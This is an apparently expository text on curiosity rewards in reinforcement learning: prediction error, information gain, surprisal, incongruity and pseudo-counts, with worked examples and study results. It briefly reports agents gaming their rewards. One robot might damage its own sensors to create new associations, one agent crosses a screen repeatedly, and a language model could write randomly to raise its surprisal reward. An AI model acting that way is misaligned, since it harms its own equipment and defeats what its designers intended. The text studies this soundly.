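Prediction error became a popular reward in deep reinforcement learning (where neural networks choose the actions) largely because of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, designed it for agents that observe images. Predicting every pixel is difficult and often pointless, since an agent watching leaves in a breeze would keep making large errors about something that has no effect on it. They divide the sources of change into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it, such as another driver's car, and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. Good features would cover the first two and leave out the third.

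The module works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the current image and the next one into two lists of features, $\phi(x_t)$ and $\phi(x_{t+1})$.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took, and this task also trains the encoder, as in Badia and colleagues' later agent.
3. A forward model predicts the next list from the current list and the action.
4. The reward is the forward model's squared error times a constant: $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \hat{\phi}(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$.

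With $\eta = 1$, a prediction of (0.5, 0.1) and an outcome of (0.9, 0.4) give a reward of $(0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125$. As the forward model trains on similar situations, the error and the reward fall, which gives the agent a reason to go elsewhere.

The inverse model should make the encoder ignore leaves, but it may also make the encoder ignore approaching cars. A car that another person drives doesn't help the inverse model predict which action the agent has just taken, so the encoder has no more need to represent the car than the leaves. The module can therefore leave out things that affect the agent, even though Pathak and colleagues wanted it to keep them.

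In 2017 the module did well in two games, though later methods such as the impact reward soon outperformed it. In *VizDoom*, the game rewarded the agent only for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms within 2,100 steps. A standard agent of the time never found the vest from a starting point 270 steps away, but with the module it always did. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in 66% of runs, probably two out of three. A version that predicted pixels instead of features did as well as the full module from 270 steps but never succeeded from 350.

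In *Super Mario Bros.*, Pathak and colleagues trained the agent on curiosity alone. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies without getting points for either, probably because an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same part of the level, which soon becomes predictable. The agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, because crossing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

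The next test was whether this experience helped on other levels. The table gives the average distance the agent covered:

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) | 455.5 | 42.2 |

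Level 2 takes place at night, so the agent did badly there at first but adapted with further training. On Level 3, more training made it worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and already predicted everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its skills decayed. When a reward fades in familiar places, it also stops maintaining the behaviour learned there.

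### Information gain as a reward

Bayesian surprise is also called information gain, mostly in work on exploration. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes an early reward of this kind. The agent keeps a table of how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities. After every step, it receives a reward based on how much the frequencies changed. The paper proposes three measures of this change: the sum of the absolute changes, the absolute change in entropy, and the KL divergence of the new frequencies from the old. Each takes a number of operations proportional to the number of states.

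In their small test world there are ten states and ten actions. In the first nine states, nine of the actions do nothing and the tenth leads to the next state. In the last state, every action leads to a random state, so almost everything worth learning is there. The table shows how far the agent's probabilities were from the true ones, as a sum of KL divergences:

| Steps taken | Random actions | Reward for change in entropy |
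|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3.40 | 40.59 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

The rewarded agent did much worse at first, because it needed time to discover where there was something to learn. In a larger world with 100 states, it came close to complete knowledge after 26 million steps, while random actions took 1.6 billion. Storck and colleagues compared their method only with random exploration, and they mention another environment in which curiosity slowed work on a task.

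Their KL version has an easily copied flaw. To avoid dividing by zero, it skips any outcome whose old or new frequency is zero. Suppose a switch has lit a lamp nine times out of nine and the lamp stays dark on the tenth press. The frequency of "lit" falls from 1 to 0.9, which contributes $0.9 \ln 0.9$, or about −0.095, and "dark" is skipped because its old frequency was zero. The agent therefore gets a negative reward for the most informative press so far. An agent that starts from a Beta(1,1) prior instead has no zero frequencies and gets a Bayesian surprise of 0.378 nats from the same press.

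A related mistake is to measure learning as a fall in entropy, as Oudeyer and Kaplan do in writing the information-gain reward. Suppose a robot gives a 90% probability to its owner keeping the brush on the table and 10% to the drawer. It then finds bristles in the drawer and considers the two places equally likely. The entropy of its beliefs has risen from 0.47 bits to 1, so the reward would be −0.53, although the robot has learned that it was too confident. The KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 0.74 bits. The fall in entropy and the KL divergence are equal when averaged over everything that could happen, so the choice matters only when the program rewards single observations, as it usually does.

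A table of frequencies is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculate in *VIME* that, for a simulated walking robot with 26 numbers describing its state and actions, dividing each number into only ten ranges would require a table with $10^{26}$ entries. Their method, variational information maximizing exploration, replaces the table with a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has a single value for each connection strength, or weight, whereas this one has a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The distributions represent the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

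Exact Bayesian updating is impossible for such a network because it would require summing over every possible combination of weights. Variational inference instead searches for the closest match to the exact answer among simpler distributions, which here treat all weights as independent. The search maximises how well the network predicts the data, minus the KL divergence of the new distributions from the old, so the weights change only as far as the data justify.

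To calculate a reward, the program works out how a single observation would shift each weight and then takes the KL divergence of the shifted beliefs from the current ones. If only the means move, each weight contributes

$$\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 \sigma^2 g^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, or how strongly the network's misfit with the observation depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ is a step size. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight with a gradient of 10 contributes 0.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 0.005 if $\sigma$ is 0.01. The main difference from rewarding the error itself is that an error adds little reward if it concerns weights the agent is already sure of.

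The program then divides each reward by a typical value from recent rounds, so rewards stay near 1 even when the agent has little left to learn. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless because by then the reward is about the same everywhere, so it doesn't steer the agent toward any particular action. They also tried the reversed divergence and found no significant difference, as expected when each observation changes the beliefs only slightly.

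The information-gain reward was tested on simulated control tasks, such as driving a car out of a valley, where the agent was otherwise rewarded only when it succeeded. An agent that moved randomly almost never reached the goal, and one rewarded for the prediction error of a similar network also did poorly. With the information-gain reward, the agent reached the goal in most cases. This is good evidence that weighting errors by uncertainty helps, at least in small simulated tasks.

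The comparison with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module is less clear. In the *VizDoom* test that starts 270 steps from the goal, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 100% for their module and 46.1% for VIME. But the two rewards were used with different learning algorithms, and the VIME figure comes from another research group. The learning algorithm used with VIME scored 26% without a curiosity reward, so information gain did help.

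VIME is also slower, because each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. *VASE* (2019) reports that Achiam and Sastry used surprisal as the reward instead, which ran faster but did not do as well. VIME's exploration also depends on how well its network represents uncertainty. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced the network with one that does this better, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested.

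If a reward should fade once the agent understands its surroundings, information gain is a better measure than prediction error, which fades only if the surroundings are predictable. A common correction is to reward the agent for learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise also describes human attention. They recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 video clips of street scenes, television programmes and video games. Four of them watched each clip, and the recordings contained 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another.

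A program computed how surprising each part of every frame was. It passed small patches through 72 simple detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion, estimated what each patch normally looks like, and measured how much the new frame changed that estimate. Itti and Baldi then compared the surprise where people looked with the surprise at random points.

About 72% of saccades went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure rose to 76% for places that at least two viewers chose, 80% for at least three and 84% for all four. The surprise maps were sparse, so probably fewer than half of random points were above average, which makes 72% a stronger result than it would be if chance were 50%. Surprise also did better than five other measures. It scored nearly 20% higher than the next best, which measures how much a point stands out from its surroundings, and 60%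 higher than the entropy of each patch. A blinking light, for example, keeps standing out from its surroundings but is surprising only for a moment.

The study shows that surprise predicts gaze better than the competing measures, but not that surprise causes eye movements. The model does not represent the meaning of a scene, so it cannot detect that a familiar actor in the wrong film is surprising. Itti and Baldi (2009) later published the work in a journal with the same main figures, but a separate experiment gave weaker results. In *Characterizing surprise in humans and monkeys*, Berg, Boehnke and colleagues (2006) showed 115 clips to four people and three monkeys, and found that 59% of the people's gaze shifts and 56% of the monkeys' went towards surprising places.

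More surprise may not always attract more attention. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, found that monkeys attended most to moderately surprising events, even without a reward for doing so. This is consistent with the gaze study, which might not have detected a drop in attention at the highest levels of surprise because it compared places with above-average surprise to the rest.

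### Surprisal in language models

Surprisal is easy to compute with a language model. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text so far, so computing surprisal only requires taking a logarithm. Linguists use this quantity, which Barto and colleagues call lexical surprisal, to study how people read. If a model reads "the robot put the brush in the" and gives "drawer" a probability of 0.2 and "refrigerator" 0.001, their surprisals are 2.3 and 10 bits. Prediction error is less natural here because there is no obvious distance between two words.

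The surprisal of a whole passage is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so long passages score higher than short ones unless the program divides by their length. Wording also affects the score. An odd paraphrase of "The test failed" has a higher surprisal than the original, though both mean the same thing. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* similarly argues that, for human readers, surprisal measures how predictable a stimulus is, not how useful or relevant it is.

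Surprisal measures surprisingness only when the text comes from outside the model, such as from a web page, a person's reply or the output of a program. If a program rewards a model for the surprisal of words the model itself chose, the average reward equals the entropy of the model's choices. This reward encourages variety, and the model can increase it by writing more randomly.

Bayesian surprise is harder to obtain, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. One workaround is to list a few hypotheses and have the model give each a probability before and after it reads something. Suppose an agent looking for a software fault gives 0.7 to a faulty cable and 0.3 to a full disk, then revises these to 0.1 and 0.9 after reading a log file. The KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 1.15 bits. A page of random serial numbers would have a far higher surprisal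 but leave both probabilities unchanged.

The result depends on the list, since the agent cannot register a cause that is missing from it. It also depends on the probabilities the model outputs, which may not follow Bayes' rule. An agent may raise its probability that the disk is full because the word "disk" appears often in the log file, even if nothing in the file is evidence of a full disk.

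## Measuring incongruity

Surprisal can measure incongruity as well as surprisingness if the agent's model bases the probability of one part of a stimulus on the other parts. For example, a turtle's body leads a viewer to expect a turtle's head, so an elephant's head on that body would have a high surprisal.

### The surprisal of a part given the rest

The basic measure for a part $x_i$ of a stimulus is

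$$\text{incongruity of } x_i = -\log P(x_i \mid \text{other parts})$$

Suppose an agent has seen 1,000 drawings of animals and tallied their heads and bodies:

| | Elephant's body | Turtle's body |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant's head | 498 | 2 |
| Turtle's head | 2 | 498 |

Half of the drawings have an elephant's head and half have a turtle's body, so both parts are common. But only 2 of the 500 turtle bodies have an elephant's head, a probability of 0.004, which gives a surprisal of 7.97 bits. A turtle's head on the same body has a surprisal of 0.006 bits.

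This measure also gives high scores to parts that are rare but not incongruous. Suppose hats come in 250 equally common colours, and people choose a hat without regard to their scarf. A purple hat then has a probability of 0.004 beside a red scarf, so it also scores 7.97 bits. But the outfit is no more incongruous than the green hat and red scarf discussed earlier.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates the two cases. It compares how often two parts occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

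$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

PMI is positive for parts that tend to occur together, zero for unrelated parts and negative for parts that rarely meet. Rearranging the formula gives

$$-\log P(x \mid y) = -\log P(x) - \text{PMI}(x, y)$$

The surprisal of a part given its companion is therefore the part's own rarity minus the PMI.

| Part and companion | Surprisal of the part alone | Surprisal given the companion | PMI |
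|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle's head, turtle's body | 1 bit | 0.006 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Elephant's head, turtle's body | 1 bit | 7.97 bits | −6.97 bits |
| Purple hat, red scarf | 7.97 bits | 7.97 bits | 0 bits |

A strongly negative PMI is closer to Berlyne's idea of incongruity than a high surprisal is. Berlyne, as quoted by Knight, requires an incongruous combination to differ from one "that the organism has learned to treat as more likely". Knight suggests that an altered figure may be merely novel if the altered element is rare everywhere, but incongruous if it is rare only among the elements around it.

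Knight bases this on older observations of fear. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that chimpanzees fled from crude stuffed toys of oxen and donkeys, animals they knew, but examined unfamiliar wooden shapes with only some caution. Donald Hebb saw laboratory chimpanzees become frightened when an experimenter wore the animal caretaker's familiar coat. Both cases fit the idea that a wrong combination of familiar parts has an effect that novelty alone does not, although a stuffed ox also differs from a wooden shape in many other ways.

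PMI is symmetric, so it cannot identify which part of a stimulus is out of place. The conditional surprisal of each part given the others can do this if the stimulus has enough parts. In a refrigerator that holds milk, eggs, butter and a hairbrush, the hairbrush is improbable given the food, while the milk is still probable given the eggs, butter and hairbrush.

The program must also combine the parts' scores into one score for the stimulus. Adding them counts the same mismatch more than once. The elephant-headed turtle would score 7.97 bits for its head and 7.97 for its body, a total of 15.94, although the surprisal of the whole drawing is only 8.97. Averaging them hides a single odd object among many ordinary ones. Taking the maximum avoids both problems, but the score then depends on one estimate, which may be wrong.

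If the agent keeps updating its tally, incongruity decreases with experience. After 50 more elephant-headed turtles, 52 of the 550 turtle bodies in the tally have an elephant's head, and the surprisal falls from 7.97 to 3.4 bits.

### Where the probabilities come from

A co-occurrence table like the one above is the simplest source of probabilities, but it requires a program that can already recognise the parts and a rule for pairs that have never occurred, because a probability of zero gives an infinite surprisal. A common solution is to add 1 to every cell. If none of the 500 turtle bodies had an elephant's head, the probability would be 1/502, or 8.97 bits. If the agent had seen only one turtle, the probability would be 1/3, or 1.58 bits, which is sensible because one turtle is little evidence of what turtles look like.

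Tables also grow quickly with the number of objects. Thirty objects that may each be present or absent form about a billion combinations but only 435 pairs, so programs usually count pairs. This loses some information, because a table of pairs can show that a swimsuit rarely goes with snow but not that the two fit together next to a sauna.

Masked prediction takes all the parts of the stimulus into account. The program hides one part, and a neural network trained on many examples with hidden parts gives a probability for what belongs there. The program repeats this for each part, so an image divided into 14 rows of 14 patches needs 196 predictions.

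The score depends on the size of the mask. If the program hides one small patch of the elephant's head, the rest of the head makes that patch easy to predict, and the score is low. The score reflects the mismatch only if the mask covers the whole head, so that the network has to predict the head from the turtle's body.

With text, masked prediction differs from the surprisal given by an ordinary language model, which predicts each word only from the words before it. In "The robot keeps its brush in the refrigerator because the brush melts," an ordinary model gives "refrigerator" a high surprisal. A masked model also uses the ending, which makes the word more probable. Masked prediction therefore measures how well a word fits the finished sentence, rather than how surprising it is to someone reading along.

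A matching model suits stimuli that reach the agent through two senses. It is a classifier that receives an image $v$ and a sound $s$ and outputs the probability $D$ that they belong together. The program trains it on equal numbers of true pairs and shuffled pairs, in which the sound comes from another moment. A given combination turns up among the true pairs with probability $P(v, s)$ and among the shuffled ones with probability $P(v)P(s)$, so the best possible output is

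$$D = \frac{P(v, s)}{P(v, s) + P(v)\,P(s)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \log \frac{D}{1 - D} = \text{PMI}(v, s)$$

The classifier thus learns PMI without estimating the probability of an image or a sound, which would be much harder. For a pair as badly matched as the elephant's head and the turtle's body, $D$ would be about 0.008.

The same training works for images and sentences, and vision-language models, which process both, can score how well a caption fits a picture. A warehouse robot could use such a score to compare the label on a box with its contents. But the score would reflect the data the model's developers collected, not the robot's own experience. If the model stays fixed, a mislabelled box will get the same score on the hundredth day as on the first.

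### A reward for unexpected pairs of sight and sound

Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020), in *See, Hear, Explore*, used a matching model to make an agent curious. Their method works in four steps:

1. The program turns the latest video frames into 512 numbers with a fixed random network, and the sound of the same moment into another 512.
2. Half of the time, it gives the classifier the true pair. Otherwise it replaces the sound with one from a random moment in the same stretch of 128 steps.
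3. It trains the classifier to tell true pairs from false ones, with a smaller penalty for mistakes when the false sound resembles the true one.
4. The agent's reward is $-\log D(v, s)$ for the true pair.

With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.11 if the classifier gives the true pair a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The agent never receives the sound, which keeps the comparison with agents that only see images fair.

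By Berlyne's test this is a measure of incongruity, because the classifier compares two parts of the same moment. It also responds to novelty, since the classifier's predictions will be uncertain for images and sounds unlike any in its training data.

Dean and colleagues expected the reward to handle randomness better than a reward based on prediction over time. In their example, pressing a button produces one of three sounds at random. An agent that predicts the next sound will keep making errors, but the classifier can learn that all three sounds go with the button.

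The surprisal of each sound given the button stays at 1.1 nats however long the agent practises, but the reward can fall. If button presses make up a tenth of the agent's experience and the sounds never occur otherwise, each sound is ten times as common with the button as it is overall. An ideal classifier then gives $D = 10/11$, and the reward falls to about 0.1.

Dean and colleagues trained agents on 12 Atari games for 200 million frames using only curiosity as a reward, and used the game score only to judge the results. In 8 games, their agent did better than one rewarded for errors in predicting the future, and in 9 it did better than one rewarded for disagreement among several predictive models. On *Gravitar*, a hard game to explore, it made progress while the others hardly improved. None of the methods succeeded on the other hard games tested. They ran each method only three times,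 so small differences mean little.

The agent also explored a simulated apartment with 211 locations, where a fixed sound played from one place and the rooms' acoustics changed what the agent heard. It covered the whole apartment about three times faster than the agent that predicted the future. Random network distillation covered it at a similar speed, but the new agent visited the rarest states about eight times as often as the next-best method.

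Two further tests suggest that the matching itself helped. Giving the sound to the other methods as an extra input did not significantly improve their performance. When Dean and colleagues added random noise to the inputs in three games, their agent performed about as well as before, while the future-predicting agent did much worse in two of them.

The reward can fail when the pairing of sound and image is too easy or too hard to learn. In *Qbert*, the same sound accompanies every jump, so the classifier soon learned the pairing and the reward faded, although the agent had to keep jumping to score. In *Space Invaders*, background sounds repeat at fixed intervals whatever is on the screen, and the classifier had trouble learning even basic pairings. In *Alien*, crossing from one side of the screen to the other produces a slightly delayed sound that is hard to match with the image, so the agent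 learned to cross repeatedly.

A single reward might therefore be too narrow. When Dean and colleagues added the prediction reward to their matching reward, the combination beat prediction alone in 10 of the 12 games. In *Alien* it averaged 593, compared with 108 for matching alone and 359 for prediction alone. They also warn that a robot with their reward might learn to damage its sensors, because a damaged sensor would produce new associations.

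### The reward for unexpected salient events

Barto, Singh and Chentanez's reward for salient events, which Sun and colleagues list under incongruity, has the form

$$a\,[1 - P(s' \mid s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent was in, $s'$ is the state in which a salient event has just occurred, such as a lamp lighting up, and $a$ is a constant. The probability comes from a model that the agent learns as it acts.

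The reward fades as the model improves. Suppose the model's probability that pressing a switch lights the lamp starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way to 1 each time the lamp lights. With $a = 1$, the first three rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and the eleventh is about 0.1, so the agent has little reason to keep pressing. If the lamp is faulty and lights only half the time, the probability settles near 0.5, and the agent keeps receiving about 0.5 whenever it lights.

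Because $s$ comes before $s'$, the reward measures surprisingness. Oudeyer and Kaplan give a more general formula, $C \cdot (1 - P(\text{event}))$, where the event may be a single state or a transition between two states. To measure incongruity with this formula, a designer would treat one part of the present state as the event and condition its probability on the other parts.

The two versions give different results for a lamp that is on while its switch is off. The agent may be surprised when it enters the room. A second later the lamp is still on, as the agent would expect from the previous state, so surprisingness is close to zero. The incongruity remains because a lamp is unlikely to be on when its switch is off.

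### Synchronicity

Oudeyer and Kaplan use the name "morphological" for their rewards that compare sensor channels at the same moment. Their main example is synchronicity, which is high when channels vary together. For two channels $X$ and $Y$, the program first computes a distance from readings in a recent stretch of time:

$$d(X, Y) = \frac{H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)}{H(X, Y)}$$

$H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known, and $H(X, Y)$ is the entropy of the two together. The synchronicity of the pair is $C/d$, where $C$ is a constant, and the reward adds up the synchronicities of all pairs. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer are each on half the time, and $C$ is 1:

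| Lamp and buzzer | Distance | Synchronicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| In the same state 90% of the time | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| Always in the same state | 0 | Infinite |

A program needs a lower limit on the distance and must leave out the pairing of each channel with itself, which always has a distance of 0. A lamp and a buzzer that are always in opposite states also have a distance of 0, because the state of either one can be worked out from the other.

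Synchronicity is closely related to PMI. The average PMI over all the readings is the mutual information $I(X; Y)$, and the distance equals $1 - I(X; Y)/H(X, Y)$. The reward therefore rises as the channels fit together better, while incongruity falls. A robot with this reward might keep shaking a rattle because it sees, hears and feels each movement at the same time.

Rewarding the distance instead would not measure incongruity either. A television's picture and a refrigerator's hum are unrelated, so their distance would always be high, although nobody expects them to match. An average over time also hides single events. If the lamp and the buzzer agree 90% of the time and the lamp now lights in silence, the silence has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but the synchronicity falls only slightly.

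The reward for synchronicity, like the reward for raw change, does not fade as the agent learns. It may still help draw a robot's attention to things that belong together, such as a face and a voice.

### Experiments with incongruous pictures

To test whether incongruity attracts people, Berlyne showed them pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered. The altered pictures included a dog with an elephant's head and a camel with a lion's head. In the first experiments, published in 1957, students pressed a lever to see a picture for 0.14 seconds, and could press as often as they liked before asking for the next one. They pressed more often for the incongruous pictures.

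The students said they had stopped pressing once they had identified the picture, so the extra presses may only show that altered animals are harder to recognise. Berlyne therefore showed people an altered and an ordinary picture side by side for ten seconds and measured how long they looked at each. They looked longer at the altered one, even when he gave them two minutes, ample time to recognise both. In a later study, people rated the altered pictures as more interesting but the ordinary ones as more pleasing.

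Children respond in a similar way. Connolly gave 60 schoolchildren a picture book with 15 ordinary animals and 15 that combined an animal's head with the body of another animal, a car or an aeroplane. The children looked longer at the mixed figures, and their facial expressions changed for longer. When Connolly asked for names, 65% of the kindergarteners, 75% of the second-graders and 95% of the fourth-graders acknowledged both parts of the mixed figures. A child has to notice both parts to find them incongruous, so the younger children who named only one may have been responding to something else.

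None of these experiments isolates incongruity, because a camel with a lion's head is also new to the viewer and more complex than an ordinary camel. In Knight's study of altered drawings, a drawing's average incongruity rating correlated strongly with its unfamiliarity (0.87) and its complexity (0.82).

Knight's ratings do, however, allow a rough check on the idea that incongruity depends on probability. On a scale from 1 to 7, students gave living figures these average ratings:

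| Alteration | Head | Leg |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 5.43 | 4.33 |
| Wrong | 5.94 | 5.35 |
| Misplaced | 6.12 | 5.78 |
| Wrong and misplaced | 6.48 | 6.24 |

Conditional surprisal would predict the lowest and highest ratings in this table. People sometimes see animals with a missing or hidden leg, but a part that is both wrong and misplaced is improbable in kind and in position. The scale may compress the differences because ratings cannot exceed 7, while surprisal has no upper limit.

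## Where the four measures agree and where they conflict

Two agents can watch the same events and disagree about which was the most interesting if one scores novelty and the other scores change. For example, suppose an agent watches three lights, A, B and C, and listens to a loudspeaker. At every step one light comes on and a tone sounds. For eight steps the lights alternate, A, B, A, B and so on, while C stays off. A always comes with a low tone and B with a high one.

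The ninth observation could be any of four: (A, low), (B, high), (C, low) or (A, high). The agent scores each one as follows:

- **Novelty** is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has met the same light with the same tone.
- **Change** is the share of the two channels, light and tone, that differ from the eighth observation, (B, high).
- **Surprisingness** is the surprisal of the light given the light before it. A has followed B three times, and nothing else has. Adding 1 to the count for each of the three lights gives A a probability of 4/6, and B and C 1/6 each.
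- **Incongruity** is the surprisal of the tone given the light. A has come with a low tone four times out of four. Adding 1 for each tone gives "low" a probability of 5/6 and "high" 1/6. For C, each tone has a probability of 1/2.

| Ninth observation | Novelty | Change | Surprisingness | Incongruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, low) | 0.447 | 1 | 0.585 bits | 0.263 bits |
| (B, high) | 0.447 | 0 | 2.585 bits | 0.263 bits |
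| (C, low) | 1 | 1 | 2.585 bits | 1 bit |
| (A, high) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.585 bits | 2.585 bits |

(A, low) continues the pattern. It scores lowest on novelty, surprisingness and incongruity but highest on change, so an agent that seeks change would watch the alternation indefinitely. (B, high) repeats the previous light and sound when a switch to A was due, so it involves no change. It is as surprising as the first appearance of C, since neither B nor C has ever followed B, but it scores lower than C on novelty, change and incongruity.

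(C, low) has the highest score on every measure except incongruity. Its incongruity is 1 bit because the agent doesn't know which tone belongs to C and gives both the same probability. The pointwise mutual information is zero for (C, low) and −1.585 bits for (A, high). In (A, high), the light and tone are both familiar and the light came on when it should. Only the pairing is wrong, and the surprisingness score doesn't reflect that because it covers only the light.

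Two measures conflict if they rank some pair of observations in opposite orders. Five of the six pairs of measures conflict here. For example, novelty ranks (A, high) above (B, high), while surprisingness ranks it below. Novelty and incongruity are the only pair that doesn't conflict, because their formulas are closely related.

### Incongruity as part of surprise, and as corrected novelty

An agent could forecast the tone as well as the light. The surprisal of the whole observation then follows from the chain rule of probability:

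$$-\log P(\text{light, tone} \mid \text{past}) = -\log P(\text{light} \mid \text{past}) - \log P(\text{tone} \mid \text{light, past})$$

In this agent's model, the tone depends only on the light that accompanies it, so the last term is the incongruity score. The joint surprise of (A, high) is 0.585 + 2.585 = 3.17 bits. The same calculation gives 0.85 bits for (A, low), 2.85 for (B, high) and 3.58 for (C, low). The rule formalizes Berlyne's idea that incongruity is a kind of surprise in which no time passes.

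(B, high) and (A, high) have similar joint surprise, but one comes from a light that failed to switch and the other from a wrong tone. A program that records only joint surprise therefore cannot distinguish them. Adding an incongruity score to joint surprise counts the mismatch between light and tone twice.

The total also doesn't determine how much of the surprise is incongruity. Suppose the program considers the tone before the light. Its model gives a high tone a probability of $\frac{4}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{5}{6} + \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$, or 1.585 bits of surprise. Given the high tone, light A also has a probability of 1/3, which adds another 1.585 bits. The total is still 3.17 bits, but the amount due to the mismatch has fallen from 2.585 to 1.585. A designer who reports incongruity should therefore state which part of the observation served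 as the context.

The link with novelty comes from the counts. If $L$ is the number of times the light has come on, the smoothed probability of the tone is $(N+1)/(L+2)$, so

$$\text{incongruity} = \log_2(L+2) - \log_2(N+1)$$

Novelty depends only on $N+1$. If the program counts whole observations and ignores how often each light appears, the first term disappears and the rest measures novelty. The observations (C, low) and (A, high) therefore tie on novelty, both with $N = 0$. They differ on incongruity because the agent has met A four times without hearing a high tone, but has never met C.

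With more experience, novelty and incongruity can also rank two events in opposite orders. Suppose A has come on 1,000 times, 30 of them with a high tone. The next (A, high) has a novelty of 0.18 and an incongruity of 5 bits, while a first (C, low) still has a novelty of 1 and an incongruity of 1 bit.

### Counts and information gain

Novelty is also related to Bayesian surprise, or information gain. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions,

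$$\text{information gain} \le \text{prediction gain} \le \frac{1}{N'}$$

where $N'$ is the pseudo-count and prediction gain is the rise in the logarithm of an observation's probability when the model trains on it once.

The theorem applies to a mixture model, which has a set of hypotheses about how often each observation occurs and a weight for each hypothesis. The model's probability for an observation is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each observation. Information gain is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old. The theorem also requires that no hypothesis lower the probability of an observation immediately after it occurs.

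The proof of the first inequality splits prediction gain into three parts. One is the information gain itself. Another is how far the weights would move again if the same observation came a second time, and this is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The last is the average prediction gain of the single hypotheses, which the condition keeps from being negative. For the second inequality, the definition of the pseudo-count rearranges to

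$$\frac{1}{N'} = \frac{e^{PG} - 1}{1 - p'}$$

where $PG$ is the prediction gain and $p'$ the probability after training. Dividing by $1 - p'$ can only make the result larger, and $e^{PG} - 1$ is never less than $PG$.

The lights and tones make a convenient test. There are six possible observations, three lights times two tones. If the agent starts out treating all sets of frequencies for the six as equally likely, its mixture gives the same probabilities as a tally with 1 added to each count. The pseudo-count is then exactly $N + 1$, and its inverse square root is the novelty score in the table above. Gains are in nats:

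| Ninth observation | Information gain | Prediction gain | $1/N'$ | $1/\sqrt{N'}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, low) or (B, high) | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.2 | 0.447 |
| (C, low) or (A, high) | 0.387 | 0.624 | 1 | 1 |

All four columns put the observations in the same order. In this sense the theorem connects novelty and information gain, because an agent that has seen something many times has little left to learn about how often it occurs. The theorem is also useful in practice because information gain is often too hard to compute for a complex model, whereas prediction gain needs only two probabilities.

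The theorem does not connect novelty and surprisingness. A density model ignores the order of events, so it gives (B, high) and (A, low) the same score, although only one of them breaks the alternation. An agent can also compute information gain about which event follows which. If it learns the probabilities of the light after B in the same Bayesian way, it gains 0.039 nats from seeing A and 0.342 nats from seeing B or C, so this information gain increases with surprisingness. Information gain is therefore not tied to any one of the four variables, and its meaning depends on the model it is computed for.

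The theorem also gives only an upper limit on information gain. A high pseudo-count guarantees a low information gain, but the gain can also be low when the pseudo-count is low. For example, if a mixture contains only one hypothesis, a plain tally, its single weight never changes and its information gain is always zero. Yet for a state seen twice in ten observations, the prediction gain is 0.31 and $1/N'$ is 0.5. A neural density model usually has no weighted hypotheses, so only the second inequality applies to it, provided that training on an observation raises the probability the model assigns to that observation.

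Bellemare and colleagues conclude that a reward of $1/\sqrt{N'}$ makes an agent explore at least as much as a reward for information gain does. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* likewise describes the pseudo-count reward as close to prediction gain but more conservative in the long run. At a pseudo-count of 100, prediction gain is at most 0.01, while the pseudo-count reward is 0.1. Bellemare and colleagues reject rewards proportional to immediate information gain because rewards that shrink as fast as $1/N$ cannot guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. They note, however, that Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 that maximising the sum of all future information gains does lead to optimal behaviour, so the problem is looking only one step ahead.

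"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" calls counting and intrinsic motivation "two sides of the same coin", a broader claim than it proves. It also says that VIME's reward approximates prediction gain. But VIME's network predicts the result of an action, so its reward measures what the agent learns about the consequences of its actions, which a count of states leaves out.

### How people use novelty and surprise

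If novelty and surprisingness are different quantities, people may use them for different purposes. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Novelty is not surprise* with a maze of pictures. Participants saw a picture with four grey discs below it and clicked a disc to move to another picture. Their task was to find a goal picture by the shortest route.

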